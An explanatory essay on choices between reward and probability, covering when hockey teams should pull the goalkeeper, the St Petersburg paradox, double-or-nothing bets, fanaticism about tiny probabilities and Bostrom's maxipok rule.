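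The trade-off between reward and probability has a different explanation in cattle breeding. A farmer buying bull semen considers the extra profit expected from a bull's daughters and the chance that insemination will succeed. Breeding companies don't offer bulls that are poor on both measures, because nobody would buy them. Leaving these bulls out makes higher profit seem to go with lower fertility among the rest. Among all 1,905 bulls from which companies choose, the correlation between profit and fertility is only −0.13, a third as strong as in the catalogue.

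For academics deciding where to submit a paper, the payoff is a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often its articles are cited, and the probability is its acceptance rate. Prestigious journals attract the most submissions and have limited space, so they reject a larger share. Social norms can also make larger rewards less likely. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. The more the proposer keeps, the more often the other player refuses, even though refusing costs that player money.

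Pleskac and Hertwig argue that people who don't know the odds of a gamble guess them from the size of the prize. They offered 138 students a gamble that cost $2 and had a prize of $2.50, $4, $10 or $20, without revealing the chance of winning. A student who assumes the bet is fair would guess an 80% chance for the smallest prize and 10% for the largest. The researchers present evidence that people do infer lower chances from larger prizes.

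The shortcut is much less reliable for journals than for roulette. A correlation of −0.26 means differences in impact factor account for only about 7% of the variation in acceptance rates. An author who assumes that every prestigious journal is a long shot may overlook one that is better known and more likely to accept the paper than the one they choose.

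## A hockey team one goal behind

A basketball team is two points behind and has time for one last shot. A two-point shot that goes in 50% of the time averages 1.00 points, and a three-point shot that goes in 33% of the time averages 0.99. But the two-pointer only ties the game. If the team wins overtime half the time, the two-pointer gives it a 25% chance of winning, while the three-pointer gives it a 33% chance. The team should shoot the three-pointer unless it would win overtime more than 66% of the time.

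In ice hockey, each side normally has five skaters and a goalkeeper. A team that is behind late in the game can "pull" the goalkeeper for a sixth skater. The team then scores more often, but so does the opponent, who can shoot at an empty net. Pulling the goalkeeper worsens the team's goal difference on average but can improve its chance of drawing level. As in Pig, a big loss is no worse than a narrow one, so the team that is behind can take more risk.

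### The chance of drawing level

In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated how often teams score, using data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. The table gives these rates in goals per minute.

| Goalkeeper of the team behind | Goals by the team behind | Goals by the opponent | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ice | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0 |
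| Pulled | 0.118 | 0.258 | −0.14 |

Without a goalkeeper, the team scores three times as often and concedes more than six times as often. Suppose goals come at random at these steady rates. Write a for the rate of the team behind, b for the opponent's rate and t for the minutes left. The chance that anyone scores in that time is 1 − e^(−(a + b)t), and the first goal belongs to the team behind with probability a/(a + b). A team one goal behind therefore draws level before conceding again with probability

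a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

With three minutes left and the goalkeeper on the ice, there is a 20.9% chance of a goal. Half of those goals are the team's own, so its chance of tying the game is 10.4%. With the goalkeeper off, the chance of a goal rises to 67.7%. Only 31.4% of those goals are the team's own, but its chance of tying still rises to 21.3%.

| Minutes left | Goalkeeper stays on | Goalkeeper off from now on |
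|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| 6 | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 15 | 34.5% | 31.3% |

When time is short, the main danger for the trailing team is that nobody scores. Earlier in the game somebody probably will, so it matters more which team is likelier to score first.

### The best moment to pull the goalkeeper

The table's two columns cross with about 12 minutes left, but that isn't necessarily the best time to pull the goalkeeper, because a coach who waits can still do it later. According to Beaudoin and Swartz's *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, Donald Morrison's 1976 paper, the first on the subject, overlooked this. Morrison and Rita Wheat corrected the mistake ten years later in *Pulling the Goalie Revisited*.

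The right comparison is between pulling the goalkeeper now and pulling them a moment later. Let V be the team's chance of drawing level first if it pulls the goalkeeper now. Doing so adds 0.079 goals a minute to its own rate and 0.219 to the opponent's. A goal for the team raises its chance from V to 1, and a goal against lowers it from V to 0. The extra moment without a goalkeeper is therefore worth having if

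0.079 × (1 − V) > 0.219 × V

which means that V is below about 26.6%. By the earlier formula, V falls to that level with just under five minutes left.

Not waiting too long matters more than choosing the exact moment. The next table shows the chances of a team one goal behind with six minutes left.

| Time left when the goalkeeper comes off | Chance of drawing level before conceding again |
|---|---|
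| 6:00 | 28.1% |
| 5:00 | 28.4% |
| 3:00 | 27.3% |
| 2:00 | 25.6% |
| 1:00 | 22.8% |
| Never | 18.7% |

Waiting until three minutes are left to pull the goalkeeper lowers a team's chance of drawing level by about one percentage point, and waiting until the last minute lowers it by more than five. A team that draws level goes on to win about half the time, so pulling the goalkeeper earlier raises its chance of winning by roughly half as much.

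Asness and Brown recommend pulling the goalkeeper even earlier, with 6:10 left. In their model, a team that concedes a second goal can still score twice to tie. They split the game into ten-second steps and worked backwards from the end, as in the three-roll dice game. In each step, a team without a goalkeeper has a 1.97% chance of scoring and a 4.30% chance of conceding, and otherwise the score stays the same. The model measures results in league points. The NHL gives two points for a win, one for a loss in overtime or a shootout and none for a loss in the normal 60 minutes, so a tie after 60 minutes is worth about 1.5 points.

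A team two goals behind should pull its goalkeeper with 13:00 left. If it scores, the goalkeeper should return until 6:10 is left, then come off again if the team is still behind. For a team one goal behind, the gain over never pulling the goalkeeper is largest with 4:20 left, at 0.18 points. The earlier formula gives such a team a 25% chance of drawing level first with the goalkeeper off, compared with 14% with the goalkeeper on. That increase adds about five or six percentage points to its chance of winning.

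Asness and Brown estimate that over an 82-game season the best rule is worth about four league points more than never pulling the goalkeeper. But every NHL team already pulls its goalkeeper, so the gain from changing the timing is smaller. Beaudoin and Swartz estimated that gain by simulating games, including penalties and home advantage, with rates from the 2007–08 season. They compared several rules with coaches' practice at the time, which was to wait until about 1:00 remained when one goal behind and 1:30 when two behind.

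| Situation | Average points with coaches' habit | Average points with the best rule tested |
|---|---|---|
| Away team one behind, 3:00 left | 0.205 | 0.253 |
| Home team two behind, 6:00 left | 0.051 | 0.080 |
| Whole season | 83.7 | 85.2 |

Most of the season's gain came from simply pulling the goalkeeper whenever the team was behind with less than three minutes left, which raised the total to 84.7.

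Earlier studies recommended later times partly because they used different scoring rates. In Morrison and Wheat's figures from the late 1970s, a team scored 2.67 times as often without its goalkeeper and conceded 7.83 times as often. If each team normally scores 3.5 goals a game, the rule about V puts the best moment at about 2:25 before the end, within the range of 2:00 to 2:30 that Asness and Brown report for that study. When scoring rates are higher, the trailing team can wait longer. In the Asness and Brown model, doubling every rate moves the best moment to about three minutes before the end, and halving every rate moves it to more than twelve.

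### When coaches do it

Art Ross of the Boston Bruins was the first NHL coach to pull a goalkeeper, in a 1931 playoff game. Boston was a goal behind with 40 seconds left, and one newspaper called the move "a gesture of defeat", according to The Ringer's *How Hockey's Golden Age of Goalie Goals Explains the State of Sports* (2025).

Coaches have slowly moved towards pulling their goalkeepers earlier. Meghan Hall, a data analyst, found that the average time left when a team one goal behind pulled its goalkeeper rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:46 in 2019–20. The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) reports that it was 1:37 in the next season up to mid-March. Over the same period, the share of these teams that drew level rose from 13.5% to 18.1%.

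The simple formula gives a team that pulls its goalkeeper with 1:30 left a 13.5% chance of tying the game. Hall's *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (Hockey Graphs, 2020) reports an actual rate of around 15% over several seasons, so the formula is reasonably accurate. Teams two goals behind tied the game only about 1% of the time, 25 times in seven seasons.

More recent figures suggest that the trend has continued. In 2024–25, games averaged 1:13 without a goalkeeper in the last ten minutes, counting all games, according to *NHL GMs encouraged by lots of offense, parity*. That season also had a record 519 empty-net goals, nearly three times as many as twenty years earlier, according to Daily Faceoff's *Goodbye, goals*. In *Coaches Room difficulty of protecting leads* (2026), former NHL assistant coach Dan Lambert wrote that analysts support pulling the goalkeeper with 2:30 left when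 one goal behind and with 4:00 to 4:30 left when two behind. These times are still much later in the game than 6:10 and 13:00 left.

### Why coaches wait

Asness and Brown think that coaches protect their reputations. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper with ten minutes left and turns a 0–2 deficit into a 0–5 defeat will face harsh criticism, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 1–2 can say that the team played hard and was unlucky. The two defeats count the same in the standings, but people notice a bad result more when an unusual decision led to it. The coach is like the manager whose personal target differs from what is best for the company.

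Most teams that are behind late in a game lose whatever they do, so the useful comparison for teams that pull their goalkeeper is with teams that kept theirs on. Some fans and journalists instead judge the move by how often it fails. Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies* looked at 70 games involving the Edmonton Oilers in which one side pulled its goalkeeper. The team behind drew level in only four and conceded an empty-net goal in 36. The article suggests that coaches might do better to wait.

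The article's own totals also support pulling the goalkeeper earlier than most coaches used to. In about 98 minutes without a goalkeeper, teams scored 9 goals and conceded 37. The sample is small, and these rates are much worse than those in Asness and Brown's data. Even with these rates, the rule about V gives the best time for a team one goal behind to pull its goalkeeper as about 2:30 left in the game.

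Coaches also have better reasons to doubt a recommendation of 6:10. Skaters usually stay on the ice for about a minute at a time, so a team that pulls its goalkeeper early can't use its best attackers throughout. Dave Hakstol, then coach of the Seattle Kraken, told The Spokesman-Review that "the earlier you pull, the stronger your second group has to be". The measured scoring rates come mostly from the last minute or two, when the best attackers are on the ice, and probably overstate how often a team would score over six minutes. When Asness and Brown assumed a 25% lower scoring rate without a goalkeeper, the best time to pull the goalkeeper moved to about 4:00. The rate would have to fall by 60% for one minute to be the best time.

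Errors in the estimated scoring rates without a goalkeeper matter less than one might expect. An early draft of "Pulling the Goalie" set these rates about 40% too low for both teams. Correcting them moved the best time to pull the goalkeeper only from 5:40 to 6:10 left to play, because the two errors largely cancelled out.

Asness and Brown's model also ignores where the puck is. Zia Zaman's 2001 study, which they summarise, recommended pulling the goalkeeper with 8:07 left if the puck is near the opponent's goal, and 5:09 if it is near the team's own. A follow-up paper, *A Modification to Pull the Goalie*, makes the same criticism of their model. A coach may therefore be right to wait until the puck is in a good position, even if the time that is best on average has passed.

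A penalty against the opponent is a good reason to pull the goalkeeper early, because it usually leaves the opponent with one skater fewer for two minutes. Beaudoin and Swartz found that teams with six skaters against four scored a goal every 5.5 minutes and conceded one every 4.8. They also found that, while one side had no goalkeeper, referees called 84 penalties on the opponent and 44 on the side without one.

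The point for an overtime loss gives teams a small reason to wait before pulling the goalie. According to *The five trends that defined the 2025-26 NHL season* (Pidutti, 2026), the league was on pace to award 328 of these points, so about a quarter of games went past 60 minutes. The value of a tie slightly affects the best time to pull the goalie, although Asness and Brown argue that it has no effect. In their model, tying the game with six minutes left is worth about 1.36 points instead of 1.5, because either side may still score before overtime. If a tie were worth only half a win, as it is in the playoffs, the best time would be about a minute earlier, which is much too small a difference to explain why coaches wait until the last two minutes.

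The gain from better timing is also hard to see in the standings. *Does Pulling the Goalie Lead to a Playoff Appearance*, a 2024 thesis covering six seasons, found no significant effect on league points or playoff places. A gain of one or two points would be easy to miss, since luck alone typically changes a team's season total by about eight points. Coaches therefore get little feedback from results, even if the advice is right.

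### Underdogs gain from more variable play

Pulling the goalkeeper lowers the average goal difference and makes it more variable. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, shows when such a trade is worthwhile. If many plays remain, the final difference in score roughly follows a bell curve, and the chance of winning depends on

Z = (average score − opponent's average score) / √(variance of score + variance of opponent's score)

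The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The team should choose whatever makes Z largest. Z is negative for an underdog, so a larger spread brings it closer to zero and improves the team's chance, as long as the average doesn't fall too much. A larger spread lowers a favourite's chance because its Z is positive and also moves towards zero.

In Skinner's example, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots. Its opponent takes only two-point shots and makes 55% of them. Switching to three-pointers lowers the team's average from 1.0 to 0.9 points a shot but raises the variance by about 90%. Suppose the team is eight points behind and each side has ten shots left. If it takes only two-pointers, it loses by 9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and has roughly a 2.2% chance of finishing ahead. If it takes only three-pointers,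 it loses by 10 on average, but the standard deviation rises to about 5.4 and its chance of finishing ahead to roughly 3.1%.

By Skinner's formula, this team should switch to three-pointers when its deficit exceeds about 0.39 points per remaining shot. That is about four points with ten shots left and 39 with a hundred, because over a long game the average grows faster than the spread, as it did for the gambler making many small bets.

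A team therefore also changes its risk when it slows the game down or speeds it up. A weaker team can improve its chances by taking more time on each possession, so that both sides have fewer shots. Skinner finds that this can help even when the team is slightly behind, if enough time remains. A favourite should make the game less variable. A team in the lead should give its opponent one certain point rather than a 50% chance of two.

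Real opponents adapt, so a team that shoots only three-pointers will find them harder to make. Skinner accounts for this by lowering a play's success rate the more a team uses it. The best plan is then usually to mix the two kinds of shot, but the team should still take more three-pointers when it is far behind and time is short.

The average gain can be a very poor guide when a team is running out of plays. In Skinner's American football example, a run gains 3 yards 90% of the time, a short pass gains 10 yards 25% of the time and a long pass gains 50 yards 2% of the time. Their average gains are 2.7, 2.5 and 1.0 yards. If a team needs 40 yards in five plays, runs can't succeed because they gain at most 15 yards in total. Short passes succeed only if at least four of the five work, a chance of 1.6%. The long pass has to work only once, and the chance of that in five attempts is 9.6%.

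## Tiny chances of vast prizes

A long pass that works 2% of the time was the best choice for a football team that needed 40 yards. A far less likely prize can still have the higher expected value, because a large enough payoff makes up for any drop in the probability of success. Many people who would take a 25% chance of $160 over an 80% chance of $40 start to doubt this reasoning when the chance is one in a billion.

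### The St Petersburg game

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2^n, and the payoff is then 2^n dollars. Every possible result therefore adds exactly $1 to the expected value, and there is no last result:

1/2 × $2 + 1/4 × $4 + 1/8 × $8 + ... = $1 + $1 + $1 + ...

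The expected value is infinite, so a risk-neutral person should give up everything they own to play once. But the game pays $4 or less three times in four. Someone who pays $100 makes a profit only if the first six tosses are all tails, which happens one time in 64.

Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, and in 1738 his cousin Daniel published the best-known answer. Daniel proposed that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. For a player with no other money, the game would then be worth the same as a guaranteed $4. The most a player should pay rises with their wealth, from about $11 for someone with $1,000 to about $21 for a millionaire.

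This works for the original game, but a casino can make the expected utility infinite again by raising the prizes. Suppose it pays $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, squaring the prize each time. The logarithm of the prize then doubles with each toss. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. The same problem arises for any utility function that has no upper limit.

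A more practical answer is that no casino could pay the largest prizes. If the most it can pay is 2^30 dollars, a little over a billion, the expected value is only $31.

*Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (Wedell and Bockenholt, 1990) describes a 1981 computer simulation by Lopes in which 100 businesses each sold the game a million times at $100 a play. At the end, 90 of them were in profit, although a business that sold the game forever would be sure to go bankrupt.

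A million sales bring in $100 million, and the prizes typically add up to only about $20 million. The average prize per game rises by about $1 each time the number of sales doubles, so it would take around 2^100 sales, a million trillion trillion, for the average to reach $100. Until then, the danger to the business is a single huge win. The chance that any one of a million games pays more than $100 million is about 1.5%, so most of the ten failures probably happened early, before the business had built up reserves. An infinite expected value is therefore a very poor guide to the results of a million games, let alone one.

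### Double or nothing

Suppose someone can bet all their money, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises their expected wealth by 2%. The table shows what happens to $1 if they keep betting.

| Rounds | Chance of having anything | Amount if they win every round | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | $2 | $1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | $4 | $1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | $32 | $1.10 |
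| 10 | 0.12% | $1,024 | $1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | $1,048,576 | $1.49 |

Ten rounds raise the expected value by 22% and leave about one chance in 840 of having any money. A risk-neutral person never has a reason to stop, so they will eventually lose everything. A little risk aversion is enough to avoid this. Someone whose utility is money raised to a power below about 0.97 should refuse even the first round, and a Kelly bettor would stake only 2% of their money.

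The loss is nearly certain because the same money is at risk every time. If a thousand people each stake $1 once and pool the results, they finish with about $1,020, give or take $32. But when one person keeps staking the whole pot, a single loss wipes out every earlier win.

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do the most good they can, have argued over whether to accept such bets. Many are close to risk-neutral about giving, since the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major donor to the movement, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing. Cowen objected that repeated play would almost certainly end with everything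 destroyed, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to something enormously valuable. FTX collapsed later that year, but the collapse involved fraud, so it is weak evidence about whether to take such bets.

A milder version of the choice is between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the gamble with three arguments that don't rely on the long run.

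- **Coin tosses.** Suppose someone is indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or nobody. Seven tosses in a row turn one certain life into a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better on both counts.
- **Moving people around.** Suppose the 1,000 survive if someone draws ball 1 from an urn of 100 balls. It makes no difference to any one of them whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves them, since both are equally likely. Moving people one at a time until each ball saves ten turns the gamble into a certainty of saving ten.
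- **What each person would want.** If 1,000 people are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of survival. The gamble gives each of them a 1% chance, so they would all prefer it.

The last argument counts against Cowen's game, in which everyone alive would face a 49% chance of death and the people who might benefit don't exist yet. The coin-toss argument isn't limited to seven tosses. The essay accepts that, without an upper limit on utility, the argument also justifies giving up any good outcome for a tiny chance of a better one. One reader also objected that, in a real emergency, a rescuer who can certainly save one person usually has good reason to think so, while an estimate of a 1% chance could easily be wrong.

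### Fanaticism and the ladder of trades

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism roughly as the view that any certain benefit, however good, is worse than any nonzero chance, however small, of a large enough finite payoff. Anyone who maximises expected value accepts this if value has no upper limit. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion lives is worth two lives on average, so by expected value it is better than saving one for certain.

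Beckstead and Thomas show that this conclusion is hard to avoid even without expected value. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of giving 100 years, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

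A steeper ladder needs fewer trades. Suppose each step multiplies the prize by 10 and lowers its probability by 1% of its current value.

| Step | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 90% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 37% |
| 400 | 10^400 | 1.8% |
| 700 | 10^700 | 0.09% |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, since it offers ten times as many years with only a slightly lower chance of getting them. But someone who accepts all 700 has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a chance of less than one in a thousand. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the last ticket must be better than the first.

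Ordinary risk aversion doesn't prevent this. With power utility, each step is worth taking if 0.99 × 10^r is more than 1, which holds for any exponent r above about 0.004. Someone with logarithmic utility would stop after about 100 steps, but the devil could keep them going by making the prizes grow faster, as the casino did.

### Three ways out

One option is to accept every step, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. This makes a loss almost certain, and it conflicts with the very plausible rule that a gamble can't be better than every one of its possible results. If utility is unlimited, a St Petersburg game is better than any finite prize, even though all of its prizes are finite. Suppose a person owns one such game and can swap it for another, independent one. Whatever the first game paid, they would rather have the second, unplayed game, even though both offer the same prizes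 at the same odds.

Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, in which any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff. They imagine a future society that is almost sure nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. If its members were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for one instead of building a utopia.

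The second possibility is to refuse some step, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. This usually means that value has an upper limit. Suppose x years are worth x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 as x grows. After four steps, the person has a 96.1% chance of 10,000 years, which is worth 0.9511. The fifth step lowers the chance to 95.1%. Since no payoff is worth more than 1, the new ticket can't be worth more than 0.9510, so the person should refuse it however large the prize.

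This stops the devil but has several costs.

- **Small improvements can add up to something no better.** Take a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose that, in 99% of the cases where it pays off, it now saves ten times as many lives, and in the other 1% it saves one life fewer. This is clearly better. After 1,000 such changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise nobody is saved. Some timid theories imply that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.
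- **It leads to extreme caution.** Suppose a coin toss gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close to the upper limit, a timid person should refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years at the cost of one more second of misery.
- **Distant events affect the choice.** Suppose the value of a world with x good lives is also x/(x + 100). If there are no other lives, saving 10 people for certain is better than a 10% chance of saving 200. If 1,000 good lives already exist on a distant planet, the gamble is better, although neither option affects them.
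- **It still favours some long shots.** Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and further benefits count for almost nothing. It might then be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone if it isn't.

The remaining option is to give up transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The person can then prefer each new ticket to the one before and still prefer the certain year to the last ticket. But the devil could charge a small fee for each trade and another to swap the last ticket for the original one. An experimenter could do the same to people who reverse their preferences between a P-bet and a $-bet. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option, but they think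 it is reasonable to become more confident in it after seeing the problems with the others.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other funds speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives to exist in the far future, using a technology first proposed by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research is counterintuitive. A forum post on the same example states the position in its title, *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*.

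Wilkinson argues that intuition is a weak guide here because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% chance is negligible, but they also cast doubt on the feeling that each step of the ladder is an improvement.

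Wilkinson then argues that people who reject fanaticism must give up scale independence, or let tiny differences in probability matter enormously, or both. Scale independence is the principle that multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same number doesn't change which is better. Suppose someone would never give up saving 100 lives for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, but would give up saving one life for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. Multiplying the payoffs in the second trade by 100 gives a trade they would refuse.

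They could keep scale independence by also refusing to give up one life, or any smaller benefit. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, where a trivial benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson thinks both results are absurd.

People can sensibly violate scale independence when the prizes are money, for example by refusing a bet for their life savings but accepting the same bet scaled down to a few dollars. Wilkinson's case is stronger for lives, if each life counts the same however many others there are. Someone who thinks the value of a world has an upper limit already rejects that condition, so the argument mainly shows what the limit commits them to.

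Another argument concerns uncertainty about the past. Suppose someone would rather save one life for certain than take a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 10,000. They don't know how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, and their uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a high chance of extreme values. Half the probability lies within 1,000 lives of the middle.

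Saving one life brings the total amount of good in history up to a given target only if the total would otherwise fall less than one life short, and the chance of that is at most about 0.03%. With the gamble, the total reaches the target if the gamble pays off and the total would otherwise fall short by up to 10,000 lives. This is more likely whatever the target, so the person should take the gamble.

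But suppose they first spent years on research and learned what happened in the Indus Valley. If facts about the distant past shouldn't affect the choice, they would refuse the gamble whatever they discovered. Wilkinson considers it irrational to make a choice while knowing that one would reject it after learning more. The argument works only if uncertainty is very wide, and smaller chances require more. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's view that reasonable doubt about the number of inhabited planets creates enough uncertainty for chances of one in a billion, and probably for smaller ones.

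Fanatics have a similar problem. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind this argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events conflict with fanaticism itself. For example, a fanatic who owns one of the two St Petersburg games knows that, whatever it turned out to pay, they would then want to swap it for the other, but they have no reason to swap now. So the principle also counts against fanatics. Wilkinson has since defended a version of the argument about the past against such objections.

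### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response is to treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as impossible. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting. Monton argues mainly that we only live once, and a human life is too short for one-in-a-billion chances to come up.

Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves. When they try to do good for the world, the combined result of many people's choices is what matters, and long shots can be worthwhile across a large enough group. But for chances as small as those on the upper part of the ladder, the group would have to be far larger than humanity.

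The simplest version of the rule also depends on how people describe outcomes. Suppose someone has a one-in-two chance of ten more years of happy life. They could live those years in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If they count each way as a separate outcome, the rule requires them to ignore every one. Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improved version, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of results, except to break ties. This version still has a sharp threshold. In one of their examples, a particular chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

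The threshold also helps less than one might hope. People who ignore chances below one in 100,000 should still take the first 1,145 steps of the ladder, which leaves them with a chance of about one in 100,000. That is over 80 times smaller than the 0.09% chance that made the ladder seem absurd.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen raises a different objection. According to the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen accepts that ignoring small probabilities protects people from some bad bets, but argues that it doesn't remove the case for trying to improve the distant future. One reason is that the rule can fail when many people follow it. Suppose 200,000 people each control a defence system with a one-in-20,000 chance of stopping an asteroid. If they all use their systems, the chance that the asteroid hits is only about one in 22,000. If they all ignore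 chances below one in 10,000, nobody acts and the asteroid hits.

Kosonen has also argued that people who ignore small probabilities can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose a person ignores chances below one in 1,000 and owns a ticket that pays $1 million if they win two draws in a row, each with a one-in-40 chance. The overall chance is one in 1,600, so they treat the ticket as worthless and will pay a cent to swap it for one that pays $1 if they win the first draw. If they win that draw, the chance of the million is now one in 40, so they will pay to swap back, and will have paid twice to own the ticket they started with. They can avoid this by deciding on the whole plan in advance, but after winning the first draw they would then have to turn down a one-in-40 chance of $1 million in favour of $1.

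### Bostrom's maxipok rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a target rule for humanity called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The rule scores every OK outcome as 1 and every catastrophe as 0, so improving an OK outcome does not raise its score.

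The main argument for maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome is that doing so may also roughly maximise expected value. This would be true if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, because a future's value would then depend almost entirely on which group it fell into. The rule is also easier to apply, because nobody has to estimate how good each acceptable future would be.

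*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that futures probably don't divide so neatly. In its main example, small terrorist groups may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable. If the value of a free future is 100 and extinction is worth 0, the options compare like this:

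| Option | Chance of an acceptable outcome | Value if acceptable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

Under maxipok, one would choose the world government, even though it has the lower expected value. The gain in safety adds 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the loss of quality subtracts 5. By the break-even rule, the world government would be the better choice only if it made the future less than 1% worse.

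The paper considers three reasons why futures might still fall into two groups.

1. Any society that survives may end up close to the best possible one. The paper replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care.
2. There may be an upper limit on value that most surviving societies would come close to. Few people would give up a certain future of 100 billion happy people for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a world with ten times as much suffering seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, even a tiny chance of a vast, terrible future could make humanity's survival bad on average, and maxipok would then give the wrong advice.
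3. The best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so that every other future is almost worthless by comparison. The paper leaves this open, but notes that different groups could divide up the resources. If a third of them went to the best uses, the future would have about a third of the best possible value.

The paper adds that someone who is unsure whether futures fall into two groups should usually expect a range of values in between. The size of the disagreement then depends on whether people can affect that range. The paper argues that they can, because decisions made this century about values, institutions and the distribution of power may become permanent.

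Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so one example where it fails doesn't show that another rule would work better overall. One reader suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future with less than 10% of its potential value. Such changes would be existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already count them. The rule would then work in most cases, though not in the example of the world government.

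Another reader argued that maxipok is easier for rival countries to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. A government that tried to maximise the expected value of the future would have to decide what a good future looks like, and its rivals might have good reason to fear its choice.
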